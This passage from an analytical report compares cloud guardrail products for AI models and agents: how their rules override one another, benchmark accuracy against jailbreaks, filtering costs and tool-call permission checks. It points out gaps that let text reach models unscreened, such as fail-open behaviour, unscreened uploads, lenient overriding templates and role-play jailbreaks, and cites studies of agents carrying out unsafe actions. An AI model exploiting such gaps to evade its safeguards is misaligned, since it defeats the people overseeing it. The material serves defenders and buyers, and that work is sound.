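Customers can change these thresholds freely, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off. In the portal, an administrator without that approval can override the settings of the four controls on prompts and answers but cannot delete the controls.

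Microsoft says the harm filters check only the latest user message, not the earlier conversation or the system prompt. This keeps a long conversation from repeatedly triggering the same false positive. Foundry can look for hostile instructions inside a document, such as the delivery note from earlier, only if the application marks where the document begins and ends. Microsoft estimates that each scanning point adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds, so checking a prompt and its answer adds about 100 to 200. Cloudflare gives a figure of about 500 milliseconds for its proxy, though both figures are vendors' estimates for their own products.

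When two guardrails apply to the same call, Foundry uses only one. A developer can name a guardrail in the request header, which overrides the model's guardrail for that call. An agent's guardrail also replaces its model's. In Microsoft's example, a model's violence threshold is High for prompts and answers, while an agent that uses the model has a threshold of Low for both. The agent's guardrail has no violence controls for tool calls or tool responses, which Foundry can also scan for agents in a preview feature.

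| Point in the agent's run | Model's setting | Agent's setting | What Foundry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | High | Low | Scans at Low |
| Tool call | Not available for models | None | Does not scan |
| Tool response | Not available for models | None | Does not scan |
| Final answer | High | Low | Scans at Low |

By Microsoft's definitions, the agent in this example has a stricter guardrail than its model, so replacing the model's guardrail with the agent's does no harm. But the agent's guardrail also replaces the model's when it is less strict. If the shop's security team sets a model to Low and the developer of the refund agent sets the agent to High, Foundry scans the agent's traffic only at High, whereas Bedrock would have applied the stricter Low setting. A Foundry agent without its own guardrail inherits its model's, so the security team's setting applies only until someone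 assigns the agent a different one.

To keep control, the company has to limit who can assign guardrails, which Microsoft allows only with the account owner role. The request header is harder to control because a developer can add it to any ordinary call. If the header names a guardrail that does not exist, Foundry returns an error instead of running the model unfiltered.

### Google Model Armor: a floor that projects can lower

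Google's Model Armor screens traffic to Gemini models for hate speech, harassment, dangerous and sexually explicit content, prompt injection, malicious links and sensitive data. For most of these, the customer sets how confident the classifier must be before it reports a match. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a developer can apply the filters to an individual request by naming a template, which is a saved filter configuration. An administrator can instead define floor settings for a project, so that Model Armor also checks calls that name no template. If neither is in place and the platform's own safety filters are also absent, the application is protected only by the model's trained behaviour.

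Both methods can either inspect only or inspect and block. Google's command for switching on floor settings starts in inspect-only mode, so Model Armor detects harmful prompts but still lets them reach the model until an administrator changes the mode. Model Armor's findings are visible only after someone enables Google's logging service.

A template named in a request overrides the project's floor settings, so a request could be filtered less strictly than the floor requires. Google reduces this risk by rejecting any new or edited template that is less strict than the floor, but this check doesn't cover the settings for sensitive data. It also runs only when someone saves a template, so a lenient template might stay in use after an administrator raises the floor.

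An administrator can set a floor for the whole organisation or for a folder of projects, but Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* states that a project's custom settings override inherited ones. A project can also disable the inherited settings. The organisation's floor is therefore a default, and it stays in place only if the central team decides who gets permission to change it. Floors set for an organisation or folder also only regulate how people write templates, so someone has to configure each project individually for Model Armor to check its live calls to Gemini.

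Some text reaches Gemini unscreened even when the project's settings are correct. If Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or is not available in the region, the platform skips the check and continues with the request. When its own check fails, Cloudflare's proxy stops the request if the customer has set any category to "block". Model Armor's integration with Gemini also doesn't screen PDFs and other uploaded files. Google's data protection service can mask a card number, but Model Armor doesn't pass on the masked version, so it can only block a message that contains the number or let the original through.

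The platforms' rules compare as follows.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone configures it | No guardrail | A default guardrail | No screening |
| Widest central rule on live calls | The whole organisation, region by region | A model or agent in a project | A project |
| When a developer names another rule in a request | All rules run and the strictest applies | The developer's rule replaces the model's | The developer's template replaces the floor settings |
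| When the named rule does not exist | Every call in the target organisation fails, if the error is in the central policy | That call fails | That call fails |

Bedrock's design is the strongest of the three for a company that wants one rule with no exceptions, but it is also where an administrator's mistake does the most damage. Foundry gives more protection to a small company that keeps the default settings. None of these rules covers a model call that goes to another platform.

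### How accurate the filters are

Even a rule that reaches every call depends on how accurate its classifier is. AWS says its guardrails help block up to 88% of harmful multimodal content. That figure is a best case, and AWS gives no false positive rate with it, so it does not help the shop choose a filter.

*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters of three large cloud platforms without naming them. It comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which sells competing products. Unit 42 ran the tests in early 2025, finishing before 10 March, so the results are dated, but they still show how differently three filters can behave on the same prompts.

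The researchers used the same language model on all three platforms and set every filter to its strictest level. They sent 1,000 harmless prompts, including encyclopaedia questions, mathematics problems and requests to review code. They also sent 123 jailbreaks from a public collection, choosing ones that human reviewers had confirmed to work. In a separate run, they turned off the input filters to test the output filters alone. The model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks in that run, which left 14 harmful answers for the output filters to catch.

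| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts blocked, out of 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Jailbreaks blocked by the input filter, out of 123 | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| Harmful answers blocked by the output filter, out of 14 | 9 | 13 | 8 |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but produced 125 more false positives. Its filter rejected 95 of the mathematics problems. A threshold set too low might explain some of the false positives, but Platform 2 was also at its strictest setting, so Platform 2 probably had the better classifier, at least for these prompts. Platform 1 rarely blocked harmless prompts but missed almost half the attacks. On each platform, most of the jailbreaks that got past the input filters used role play, such as asking the model to answer as a detective in a story.

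Unit 42's figures for Platform 1 are slightly inconsistent. If the filter blocked 65 of 123 jailbreaks, it missed 58, but the detailed analysis counts only 51. The ranking is the same with either count. The results for output filters are weaker evidence, because 14 answers are too few to show that a filter that caught nine is better than one that caught eight.

Attacks made up about 11% of the prompts in this test, far more than a shop would normally receive. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 messages in a day and ten of them are attacks. The filter would stop nine attacks at either platform's rates, but it would also stop about 60 harmless messages at Platform 2's rates and about 1,300 at Platform 3's. When attacks are this rare, a small difference in the false positive rate matters more to the business than a few percentage points in the detection rate.

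In a more recent test that names the products, *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared Bedrock Guardrails, Azure Content Safety (the source of the classifiers in Foundry's guardrails) and Lakera Guard with their own company's product, DKnownAI Guard. They drew 1,018 items at random from eight public collections of attacks and harmful requests, relabelled each by hand, and decided that a filter should block 852 and allow 166.

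| Product | Harmful items blocked, out of 852 | Harmless items blocked, out of 166 |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 16 (9.6%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 21 (12.7%) |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 17 (10.2%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 24 (14.5%) |

The false positive rates are much higher than Platform 2's 0.6%, but the two tests used very different harmless items. Li and colleagues took theirs from collections of attacks, so all 166 resemble something harmful, and they say filters will do better on ordinary text. The differences between products on harmless items are also small. DKnownAI beat Bedrock by one item, and the best product beat the worst by eight. The two cloud filters missed clearly more attacks than the other two products. But employees of the winning vendor decided which items counted as harmful, and they treated any Azure severity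 score above zero as a block, which is stricter than any customer has to be.

Other vendors' tests give results too different to be measuring the same thing. NeuralTrust reports that its own jailbreak detector catches 92% of attacks in a test with 21,600 prompts, 18 percentage points more than Bedrock and 59 more than Azure, which would put Bedrock at about 74% and Azure at about 33%. *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, an undated leaderboard, gives Bedrock 5.7%, Google's Model Armor 10.7%, Azure 27.9% and a product from the vendor GuardionAI 84.6%. Bedrock's reported detection rate is thus 87%, 74% or 6%, depending on the test. The tests used different attacks, languages and settings, and the testers had some freedom to choose them. Li and colleagues and NeuralTrust both rank their own product first.

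Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia tried to avoid this problem in *BELLS-O* (June 2026). None of them works for a guardrail vendor, and they wrote or checked their test prompts themselves. The study compares 33 filtering systems from 17 developers, both specialised classifiers and general language models that they instructed to act as filters. It measures detection, false positives, delay and cost together.

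On plainly harmful or plainly harmless prompts, Qwen3Guard, a specialised open model, detected 94.9% of the harmful ones, blocked almost none of the harmless ones and took about 0.2 seconds. The best general models detected about as many harmful prompts but were slower. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, which partly explains the low false positive rates.

The results for jailbreaks were very different. The researchers also wrapped harmless requests in the role play and odd formatting that attackers use, and the typical specialised detector flagged half of these as attacks. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks, the same figure as in Li and colleagues' test, but it flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts, compared with 12.7% in that earlier test. Much of this gap comes from what each team counts as a false positive. Waibl and colleagues want a filter to judge whether the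 request is harmful. A vendor could reply that a customer who disguises a question about cooking as a jailbreak is at least testing the defences, and that blocking the request does little harm.

Waibl and colleagues also found that a test can accidentally favour a product. In their first run, a small model from the French company Mistral detected 97% of harmful prompts, well ahead of the other filters. They had used another Mistral model to write some of those prompts, and they suspected that the filter was picking up on the related model's style. After they had a different model paraphrase that part of the test, the filter's score fell to 94%, while the other filters' scores barely changed.

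Such comparisons can reveal weaknesses. Role play defeated filters on all three platforms that Unit 42 tested. In BELLS-O, half of the systems caught fewer than 12% of the attacks that drew dangerous words with keyboard characters. Comparisons can also show that strict settings may block far more harmless requests on one platform than on another. But a buyer can't use them to predict the error rates in a particular company's traffic. BELLS-O includes no real traffic, no attacks spread over several messages and no agents. Vendors also keep updating their filters, so a result may not describe the product that a customer buys a few months later.

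The shop can measure its own false positives before it blocks anyone. On Google's platform it can leave Model Armor in inspect-only mode for a few weeks, on Foundry it can set a model's controls to annotate, and on Bedrock it can run ApplyGuardrail over logged conversations. An employee then reads the flagged messages and counts how many came from ordinary customers. Missed attacks are harder to count because the filter doesn't mark them, so the shop has to estimate them by sending its own attacks or reading a sample of the messages that passed.

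## Why filtering moves to providers and platforms, and how far the argument holds

A buyer who can't reliably rank filters by accuracy will probably compare what they cost to run and maintain. On that comparison a separate filtering service seems bound to lose, for four reasons:

1. A filter beside the model can reuse computation that the model does anyway.
2. It adds no extra network hop, so a request doesn't have to travel to another company's servers on its way to the model.
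3. A platform can bundle the filter with access to the model, which leaves the customer with nothing else to buy or install.
4. A provider sees attacks on many customers and can use them to improve the filter for everyone.

If all four reasons are true, a separate service that checks the same text has no lasting cost advantage. This does not rule out a service that applies a different rule or sees other traffic. The four reasons are also not equally strong.

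### Reusing the model's computation

Anthropic's probe-based system needed 3.5% of the computation of the older pair of classifiers, because the probe uses activations the model already produces.

The saving grows when the model is running as an agent. The harness resends the whole conversation at every step, but the provider can cache the model's calculations for the earlier part and process only the new text. AWS's price list for the platform, *Amazon Bedrock*, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $5.50 per million input tokens, or $0.55 if the text is already cached. A probe also benefits from the cache, because the activations for a new token already reflect everything before it. The probe can therefore judge new text in context without the old text being processed again. A filter outside the model must either read the whole conversation at every step, which is expensive, or read only the new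 part, which may be misleading on its own.

But only the party that runs the model can use a probe, which reads the model's activations, and the filters that cloud platforms sell don't depend on activations. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, customers can use the ApplyGuardrail function to apply Bedrock Guardrails to models from other companies, such as OpenAI and Google. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor*, its filter also works with any model on any cloud. A filter for a model running elsewhere has only the text to work from, as a proxy does. Shared computation is therefore a good reason to filter at the model provider, but it gives a cloud platform's text filter no advantage over a proxy.

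### What the filters cost

AWS charges by the text unit, which holds up to 1,000 characters. In August 2026, Bedrock's content filters cost $0.15 per 1,000 text units, denied topics another $0.15, and personal data detection $0.10. Word filters are free. The ordinary content filter covers both harmful content and prompt attacks. The newer InvokeGuardrailChecks function charges for them separately, at $0.07 for harmful content and $0.08 for prompt attacks, so a customer who wants both pays $0.15 either way.

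Microsoft also bills text in records of up to 1,000 characters. Its *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane* says the price depends on the customer's agreement, the date and the currency. *AI Content Safety*, part of Turbo360's guide to Azure costs, gives a standard rate of $0.38 per 1,000 records for each text feature.

Google's Model Armor is free for the first 2 million tokens a month and costs $0.10 per million after that. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which scores text for harms such as harassment, violence and self-harm, is free, but OpenAI limits how many requests a customer can make.

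Filtering prices have fallen sharply. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced cuts of 80% for content filters and 85% for denied topics, which implies earlier prices of $0.75 and $1.00. Microsoft's launch price was $0.75 per 1,000 records (Zarfati, *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*, 2023), about twice the rate in Turbo360's guide. Independent vendors have to expect further price cuts, since a company that earns its money from models can afford to give the filter away.

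Current filtering prices hardly matter for a chatbot that answers single questions. AWS gives the example of a support chatbot that receives 1,000 questions an hour, with 200 characters per question and 1,500 per answer. Each exchange counts as three text units, and checking every exchange for harmful content and denied topics costs $0.90 an hour.

### Pricing a run of 40 steps

Agents are more expensive to check because they send so much text again. AWS's announcement of InvokeGuardrailChecks describes agents that often take dozens of steps for a single request. Suppose that an agent starts with 4,000 characters of instructions and adds 2,000 characters per step, which includes its tool calls and the tool responses. A filter that rechecks the whole context reads 4,000 characters at the first step, 6,000 at the second and 82,000 at the fortieth. Over the whole run it reads

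$$\sum_{k=1}^{40}\big(4{,}000+2{,}000(k-1)\big)=1{,}720{,}000$$

characters. A filter that checks only new text reads $4{,}000 + 39 \times 2{,}000 = 82{,}000$, about 21 times less. The gap widens with the length of the run, because the total for rechecking grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. At 80 steps it would be about 41 times.

| Filter | Price per million characters | Whole context at every step | New text only |
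|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock content filters | $0.15 | $0.258 | $0.012 |
| Bedrock content filters, denied topics and personal data | $0.40 | $0.688 | $0.033 |
| Azure AI Content Safety, one text feature | $0.38 | $0.654 | $0.031 |
| Model Armor, after the free allowance | about $0.025 | $0.043 | $0.002 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The figures for Model Armor assume four characters per token, a common rule of thumb for English. The Azure figures cover a single feature. According to Turbo360, Microsoft bills separately for Prompt Shields, which detects prompt injection, so a customer who also wants to check for hate and violence would probably pay twice as much.

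A company that runs 100,000 such tasks a month would pay about $25,800 for Bedrock's content filters if it rechecked everything, and about $1,230 if it checked only new text. What the company sends affects the cost more here than which vendor it uses. Rechecking everything with Model Armor costs more than checking only new text with Azure.

At AWS's prices, and with caching, the input for the same 40 steps costs about $0.37 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Rechecking the whole context with Bedrock's content filters would add about 70% to that. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the input costs about 1.5 cents, so the filters would cost some 18 times as much as the input. AWS discounts cached input by 90%, while its price list for guardrails has no such discount.

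A separate service can undercut these prices. AWS also hosts GPT OSS Safeguard 20B, an open model from OpenAI for classifying text against a policy, at $0.07 per million input tokens. A proxy could use it to reread the entire run for about three cents, plus a little for the verdicts it writes, compared with 26 cents for Bedrock's content filters. The two filters may differ in accuracy, and the proxy's operator has other costs to cover, but AWS and Microsoft still seem to charge well above the cost of the computation. Independent vendors can compete with those prices for now, but they have more trouble with Google's price and can't compete on price with a free endpoint.

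The proxy can also avoid most of the rereading. Turbo360 recommends storing the verdict on each piece of text, so that an application doesn't pay to check identical text twice. Almost everything in an agent's conversation is identical to what the filter saw one step earlier, so this would bring the cost close to the "new text only" column. But like checking only new text, judging each piece separately will miss an instruction that an attacker has split across two tool responses, and it can't identify an answer that is harmful only in light of the question. A probe with access to the whole conversation doesn't have to give up that context to avoid rereading.

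### False positives over many checks

Every check is also a chance to stop a harmless run by mistake. If a filter wrongly flags a share $p$ of harmless texts, and its mistakes are independent of each other, then the share of harmless runs that it interrupts at least once in $n$ checks is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a false positive rate of 1% and 40 checks per run, a filter would interrupt $1-0.99^{40}$, or about 33%, of these agents' harmless runs, while the same rate would annoy only one chatbot user in a hundred. The share would fall to about 21% at the 0.6% rate that Unit 42 measured for the second platform in its test, and to about 2% at the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's final system on live traffic. To interrupt no more than one harmless run in a hundred, a filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

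In practice, the filter's mistakes are correlated, particularly if it rereads the whole context. A harmless sentence that passed at step 5 will usually pass again at step 6, so the share of interrupted runs is probably lower than the formula gives. If the mistakes always fell on the same runs, only 1% of runs would be affected. But rereading makes each interruption harder to recover from. Once the filter has flagged a harmless paragraph in a tool response, retries will probably fail until the harness removes that paragraph from the context.

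A flag doesn't have to end the run. InvokeGuardrailChecks returns scores, and AWS lets the application decide what to do with them. A company could, for example, block content with a high score and have a slower, more accurate model check content with a medium score. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use the same design in their cascades, but here the customer has to build it.

### The extra hop

Filtering would add about 20 seconds to a run of 40 steps at Cloudflare's estimate of about 500 milliseconds per request, and four to eight seconds at Microsoft's estimate of 100 to 200 milliseconds for checking a prompt and its answer. But the network probably accounts for only a small part of the difference. If a round trip to a proxy takes 20 milliseconds, 40 trips take 0.8 seconds. Most of the rest is the classifier's running time, which is needed wherever it runs.

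When users see the answer as the model writes it, the delay depends more on how the filter handles streaming. Cloudflare's gateway holds a streamed answer until it is complete so that it can check the whole text. Bifrost, another proxy for model traffic, does the same when it uses Bedrock Guardrails. Waiting for the model to finish can take far longer than any network hop.

Frankly Speaking's *AI Proxies*, a newsletter article that expects separate proxies to become a large market, also treats streaming as the main technical obstacle. It argues that if a security tool adds even 200 milliseconds of delay to a programmer's terminal, engineers will write a script to get around it. It proposes a proxy that inspects tokens as they pass, on a fast global network that the vendor owns. It concedes that developers may put up with some delay because Claude takes time to respond anyway. The author is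 a customer of Cloudflare and of Formal AI, a startup that the article praises.

Running a filter next to the model doesn't automatically solve the problem. OpenAI can return moderation scores with a generated answer, but if the answer is streamed, the scores arrive only after the model has finished writing. Anthropic's classifiers can stop an answer partway because Anthropic trained them to score incomplete answers. A proxy could in principle run such a classifier on the passing stream, though its operator would have to pay for a separate model.

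### Bundling, and companies with several models

Bundling is easier to defend on engineering grounds than on speed. A company that buys a separate filter has to negotiate a contract, approve another firm to handle its data, connect its applications and keep the service running. Frankly Speaking makes this point about Formal AI, whose customers have to host the proxy themselves and so are responsible for its capacity and uptime.

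A provider can reduce all this to a setting. With OpenAI's models, a developer adds one field to the request and receives scores for the prompt and the answer without making a second call. The application still has to act on the scores and detect when it receives an error instead. Microsoft applies default safety policies to all the OpenAI models it sells in Foundry except Whisper, which transcribes speech. Google Cloud includes Model Armor in every Gemini Enterprise subscription, and subscribers to its Security Command Center can screen 3 billion tokens a month at no extra charge.

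A filter bundled with a model may still cost extra. Microsoft warns that it may bill separately for filtering models on its pay-per-use endpoints. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, Foundry doesn't charge for the guardrails feature itself, but the checks a guardrail makes count as paid Content Safety usage. Any such charges need to be included when comparing the cost of a built-in filter with that of a proxy.

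A company may be able to get models from several providers on one platform, which weakens the usual objection to bundling, that companies use more than one provider. Bedrock's price list includes models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Mistral, and an administrator can apply the same guardrail to all the text models among them. A company can also send text from other platforms to Bedrock Guardrails or Model Armor, but the filter is then a separate service, so the request makes an extra trip and the developer has to write the call.

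The objection is stronger for a company that runs applications on two or three clouds. S&P Global (2026) observes that AWS's security products focus almost entirely on protecting what customers run on AWS, and that AWS, unlike Microsoft and Google, typically doesn't sell directly into the security market. At its 2025 conference, AWS acknowledged that customers use several clouds and announced private network connections to Google Cloud, with Microsoft's Azure expected to follow. These connections make it faster to reach a filter on another cloud, but they don't give the customer a single policy for all of its clouds.

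Bundling also makes it harder to leave a provider or platform. The online shop might have spent months tuning denied topics in Bedrock. Foundry rates the severity of a harm and Model Armor reports a confidence level, so the shop can't copy thresholds between them and would have to measure its false positives again after a move. A separate proxy reduces this problem when a customer changes models, but changing proxies later creates it again.

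### Seeing attacks on many customers

A provider that discovers a new attack can protect all its customers at once. After Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier that covered every customer without requiring them to install anything. AWS also updates its guardrails automatically.

This case only partly supports the premise, because Anthropic learned of the attack from researchers, not from monitoring traffic. A provider also sees only the attacks on its own models. A security company with many customers may see the same attacker try one prompt on models from three providers, as well as the phishing email that came before. Neither providers nor security companies publish enough about what they learn from their traffic to allow a comparison.

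The same reach makes mistakes more harmful. If an update to a shared classifier raises its false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, the share of interrupted 40-step runs rises from about 4% to about 18%, under the earlier assumption of independence. The increase would affect every customer's applications at about the same time, without any change on their side. AWS recommends that customers keep testing their guardrails for this reason. OpenAI plans continuous upgrades to its moderation model and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. A jailbreak that works against one customer's filter will also probably work against all the others.

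A flaw in a separate vendor's classifier exposes all of that vendor's customers, just as a flaw in a provider's filter exposes all of the provider's. Using two filters that make different mistakes reduces this risk. A provider can do some of this itself, as Anthropic did by combining a probe with a classifier, but it can't protect customers from its own policy errors. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, every customer lost access to it at the same time.

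A company that sells a model also has a conflict of interest when it tests the filter. Blocked requests reduce sales and annoy customers, while a published failure damages the model's reputation. Independent filter companies seem to have a similar conflict, given the tests that their own products have won. It helps if the tester is the customer or a group with nothing to sell in the comparison, as in BELLS-O.

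Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* shows how a customer can do this with a separate tool. Promptfoo sends test prompts through Google's platform and records whether Model Armor blocked the prompt or the answer. The platform's ordinary responses don't include detailed results for each filter, so a tester who wants to know which filter matched, and with what confidence, has to look in Google's logs or call Model Armor directly.

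### Who buys the filter companies

Many independent filter companies have been acquired, but most of the reported buyers are not cloud platforms. The cost argument alone would predict that these companies would either be absorbed into the cloud platforms or go out of business.

| Company | Reported buyer | Buyer's main business |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Networks and security |
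| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Security |
| Lakera | Check Point | Security |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | Networks and security |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | Security |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | Security |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | AI models |

Six of the seven reported buyers sell security or network products to companies on any cloud, so the acquisitions look more like consolidation within the security industry than absorption by cloud providers. The prompt filter becomes another feature of a product the customer's security team already has, alongside firewalls and laptop protection. This is also bundling, but with security software instead of a model.

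The purchases are weaker evidence of where the filtering takes place. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had built their own filters and had little reason to buy one, so they could be taking over most of the checks without appearing in the table. Falling prices may also have persuaded the smaller companies to sell. Settling the question would require data on how much text each kind of filter processes, which a list of purchases doesn't include.

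Promptfoo is the exception. Its tools test models and filters from many companies. If a model provider owns the tester, the conflict of interest gives customers reason to ask whether it will test its owner's products as thoroughly as those of other companies.

Frankly Speaking disagrees that the established security companies will win. It expects proxies to become their own product category, as web application firewalls did. It also argues that security engineers will want to write their rules as code, while older vendors mostly offer checkboxes. It says Zscaler and Netskope will probably miss the market's early phase, but both already offer inspection for AI traffic inside Google's platform.

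### Proxies and platforms that call each other's filters

Google Cloud's *Introducing Agent Gateway ISV ecosystem for security and governance* lists 14 partners whose products work with Agent Gateway, Google's entry point for traffic between users, agents and tools. Five of these partners are also reported buyers above: Check Point, Cisco, CrowdStrike, F5 and Palo Alto Networks. Several partners inspect text for prompt injection or data leaks, while others, such as Okta, manage identities and access.

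Netskope, a critic of the model providers' own guardrails, is also on the list. Netskope's *Securing AI* (2026) describes how the connection works. Google's Service Extensions let a customer insert outside code into the path of a request. When an agent's message passes through Agent Gateway, the gateway calls Netskope's data loss prevention service, which looks for confidential data using the rules the customer has already written for email and other traffic. The gateway then blocks the message or raises an alert. According to Google Cloud, a similar integration with Broadcom's Symantec products requires no changes to application code.

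Separate proxies can also call filters that providers and platforms run. LiteLLM's proxy can call Amazon's and Google's filters, Azure Content Safety, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Microsoft Purview, which applies a company's policies against data leaks. The proxy can also send each MCP tool call to Microsoft's Agent 365 before running the tool. Microsoft Defender then returns "allow" or "block", and Microsoft records the call under the signed-in user's name.

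A proxy can sometimes do more with a platform's filter than the platform's own integration can. Inside Google's platform, Model Armor can't pass a masked card number on to Gemini. When the proxy Bifrost calls Model Armor directly and gets back masked text, it puts that text into the request and sends it to the model. The shop's customer still gets an answer, and the model never receives the card number.

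In these arrangements, the enforcement point can belong to the cloud platform and the classifier to a security company, or the other way round. The cost argument lacks this distinction. If an agent already runs on Google's platform, the customer can use Agent Gateway as the enforcement point and avoid routing traffic through another proxy. The customer can still choose the classifier, and change it without moving the agent.

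Combining filters has drawbacks. If the shop's proxy calls Model Armor and then sends the request to a Google project that also uses Model Armor, the shop pays for the same classifier to read the same text twice, and it will mostly make the same mistakes both times. Two different classifiers catch more attacks but also produce more false positives. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and their errors are independent, together they would interrupt about 55% of harmless 40-step runs, compared with 33% for one. The shop can bring this back to 33% by letting only one classifier block requests and having the other just record what it flags.

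## Deciding whether an agent may make a tool call

Text classifiers that read only a tool call cannot decide, even in combination, whether an agent may make it, because permission can depend on which agent is calling. Suppose a shop runs two agents. One handles complaints and may refund amounts below $200. The other answers questions about products and may not issue refunds. If a customer persuades the product agent to attempt a $150 refund, it proposes the same call that the complaints agent regularly makes, with the refund function, an account number and the amount 150. The shop wants to allow this call from the complaints agent and block it from the product agent, but a filter that sees only the call receives the same text in both cases and gives the same answer.

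Let $x$ be the text of the call and $c$ the facts about who is making it. The right decision, $d(x,c)$, depends on both, but a text filter computes $f(x)$ from the text alone. If $d(x,c_1)$ is "allow" and $d(x,c_2)$ is "block", $f(x)$ is wrong in one of the two cases, whatever $f$ is. Suppose 100 refund calls have the same text, and 95 come from the complaints agent, which may issue refunds, while five come from agents that may not. A filter that allows them all lets five forbidden refunds through, and a filter that blocks them all stops 95 legitimate ones. Moving the threshold or using a better text classifier doesn't help, because identical calls still get the same score.

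The argument applies only to decisions that depend on something outside the text. A filter can still catch a tool call that contains a list of card numbers. But the $900 refund for a $40 kettle contains no objectionable text, and neither do many other mistakes. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples for a retailer's agent, such as discounting products the retailer excluded or searching one customer's data during another customer's session.

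### Giving the classifier more context

A classifier may be able to tell the two refund calls apart if it also receives the conversation, the agent's instructions and the caller's role. Microsoft Foundry has a similar control in preview, called Task Adherence, which concerns whether an agent is keeping to its task. Microsoft lists it alongside hate and violence among the risks that a guardrail can check for.

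This reply answers the argument from identical text. But a classifier with more context can still be wrong, and a refund limit is supposed to hold every time. In an interview for Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, AWS's Shawn Bice gives the example of an airline that makes 100,000 booking changes a day. An error rate of 1% could strand 1,000 passengers daily. Errors also add up over a long run, as false positives do. The average error rate understates the risk from an attacker, who can keep rewording a request until it gets through.

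The added context may also be unreliable. If the classifier takes the caller's role from the conversation, a customer can claim to be a manager, and so can the author of the hostile delivery note. A classifier that receives instructions and evidence in one stream of text can make the same mistake as the model it is checking.

Two recent studies tested how well models judge tool calls when they do have context. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) compared a check on text alone with a check on the proposed call. They wrote 400 scenarios involving financial transactions, health records, email, files and databases, and system administration, and three annotators agreed on which actions were unsafe. Four models went through every scenario under four conditions. The first had no check. In the second, a check on the text alone determined whether the tool could run. In the third, the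 check considered the tool and its risk level, the arguments, the user's request and the agent's reasoning, then returned allow, warn or block. The fourth added a chance for the agent to revise its plan after a block. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that the agents carried out.

| Check | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
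| Text only | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Proposed call, with context | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Proposed call, then a revised plan | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |

Verma and colleagues report that checking before the call cuts unsafe actions by 33%. That figure compares the first row with the last, so it includes the effect of the revised plans. Without them the reduction is 27%. The difference between the text-only check and the check on the call, 8.1% against 7.7%, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.744). Every single-model rate in the table is a multiple of 0.4%, so each is probably a share of 250 unsafe scenarios. If so, the two checks differ by four actions in 1,000.

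Claude accounts for much of this. When it refused in its text, it usually made no tool call either, so reading the text was enough. For the other three models together, the unsafe rate fell from about 11.5% to 10.0% with the text check and to 8.0% with the check on the call. This is consistent with context helping, but the sample is too small to be sure. The checks did little harm to legitimate work. They wrongly flagged about 2% of cases, and the agents completed about 71% of their tasks with or without them. In system administration, 16.5% of unsafe actions still went through under the strictest condition, down from 21.5%. Verma and colleagues were testing their own company's product. Their pre-action check relies on a model's judgement, and they did not compare it with a fixed permission rule.

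The second study, *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), examines whether a call is right for the task rather than whether the agent has permission to make it. Its 580 scenarios use simulated tools in fields such as customer service, finance and email. A typical failure is creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. Before each tool step, three checks run in parallel: one validates the arguments, one looks for a required tool that the agent has skipped, and one looks for irrelevant or repeated calls. If any check finds a problem, the agent receives an explanation and tries again. After two unsuccessful retries, the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

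Without the checks, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of the 580 scenarios as the agent. With them, it succeeded in 30 of those 151 but failed 2 of the 429 in which it had succeeded before. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt instead raised its score by only 0.4 points. The test has a built-in bias, though, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the checks, generated the scenarios and graded the results, so a correction that passes the checks may also be graded favorably. The detailed result also comes from only one model in one framework.

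A fixed permission rule would have missed most of these failures, since an agent that skips a necessary step hasn't exceeded its authority. But 121 of the 151 failures remained even with the checks, and the checks would add at least 120 model judgements to a 40-step run, while a fixed rule that only compares two numbers, such as 150 and 200, needs none.

### A refund rule in Amazon's AgentCore

AWS makes that comparison with Policy, a feature of its agent platform AgentCore. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced the preview on 2 December 2025, and the feature became generally available in March 2026. Its rules use Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for permissions. A tool call passes through these steps:

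1. The harness sends the call to AgentCore Gateway, which sits between the agent and its tools. A signed token identifies the caller.
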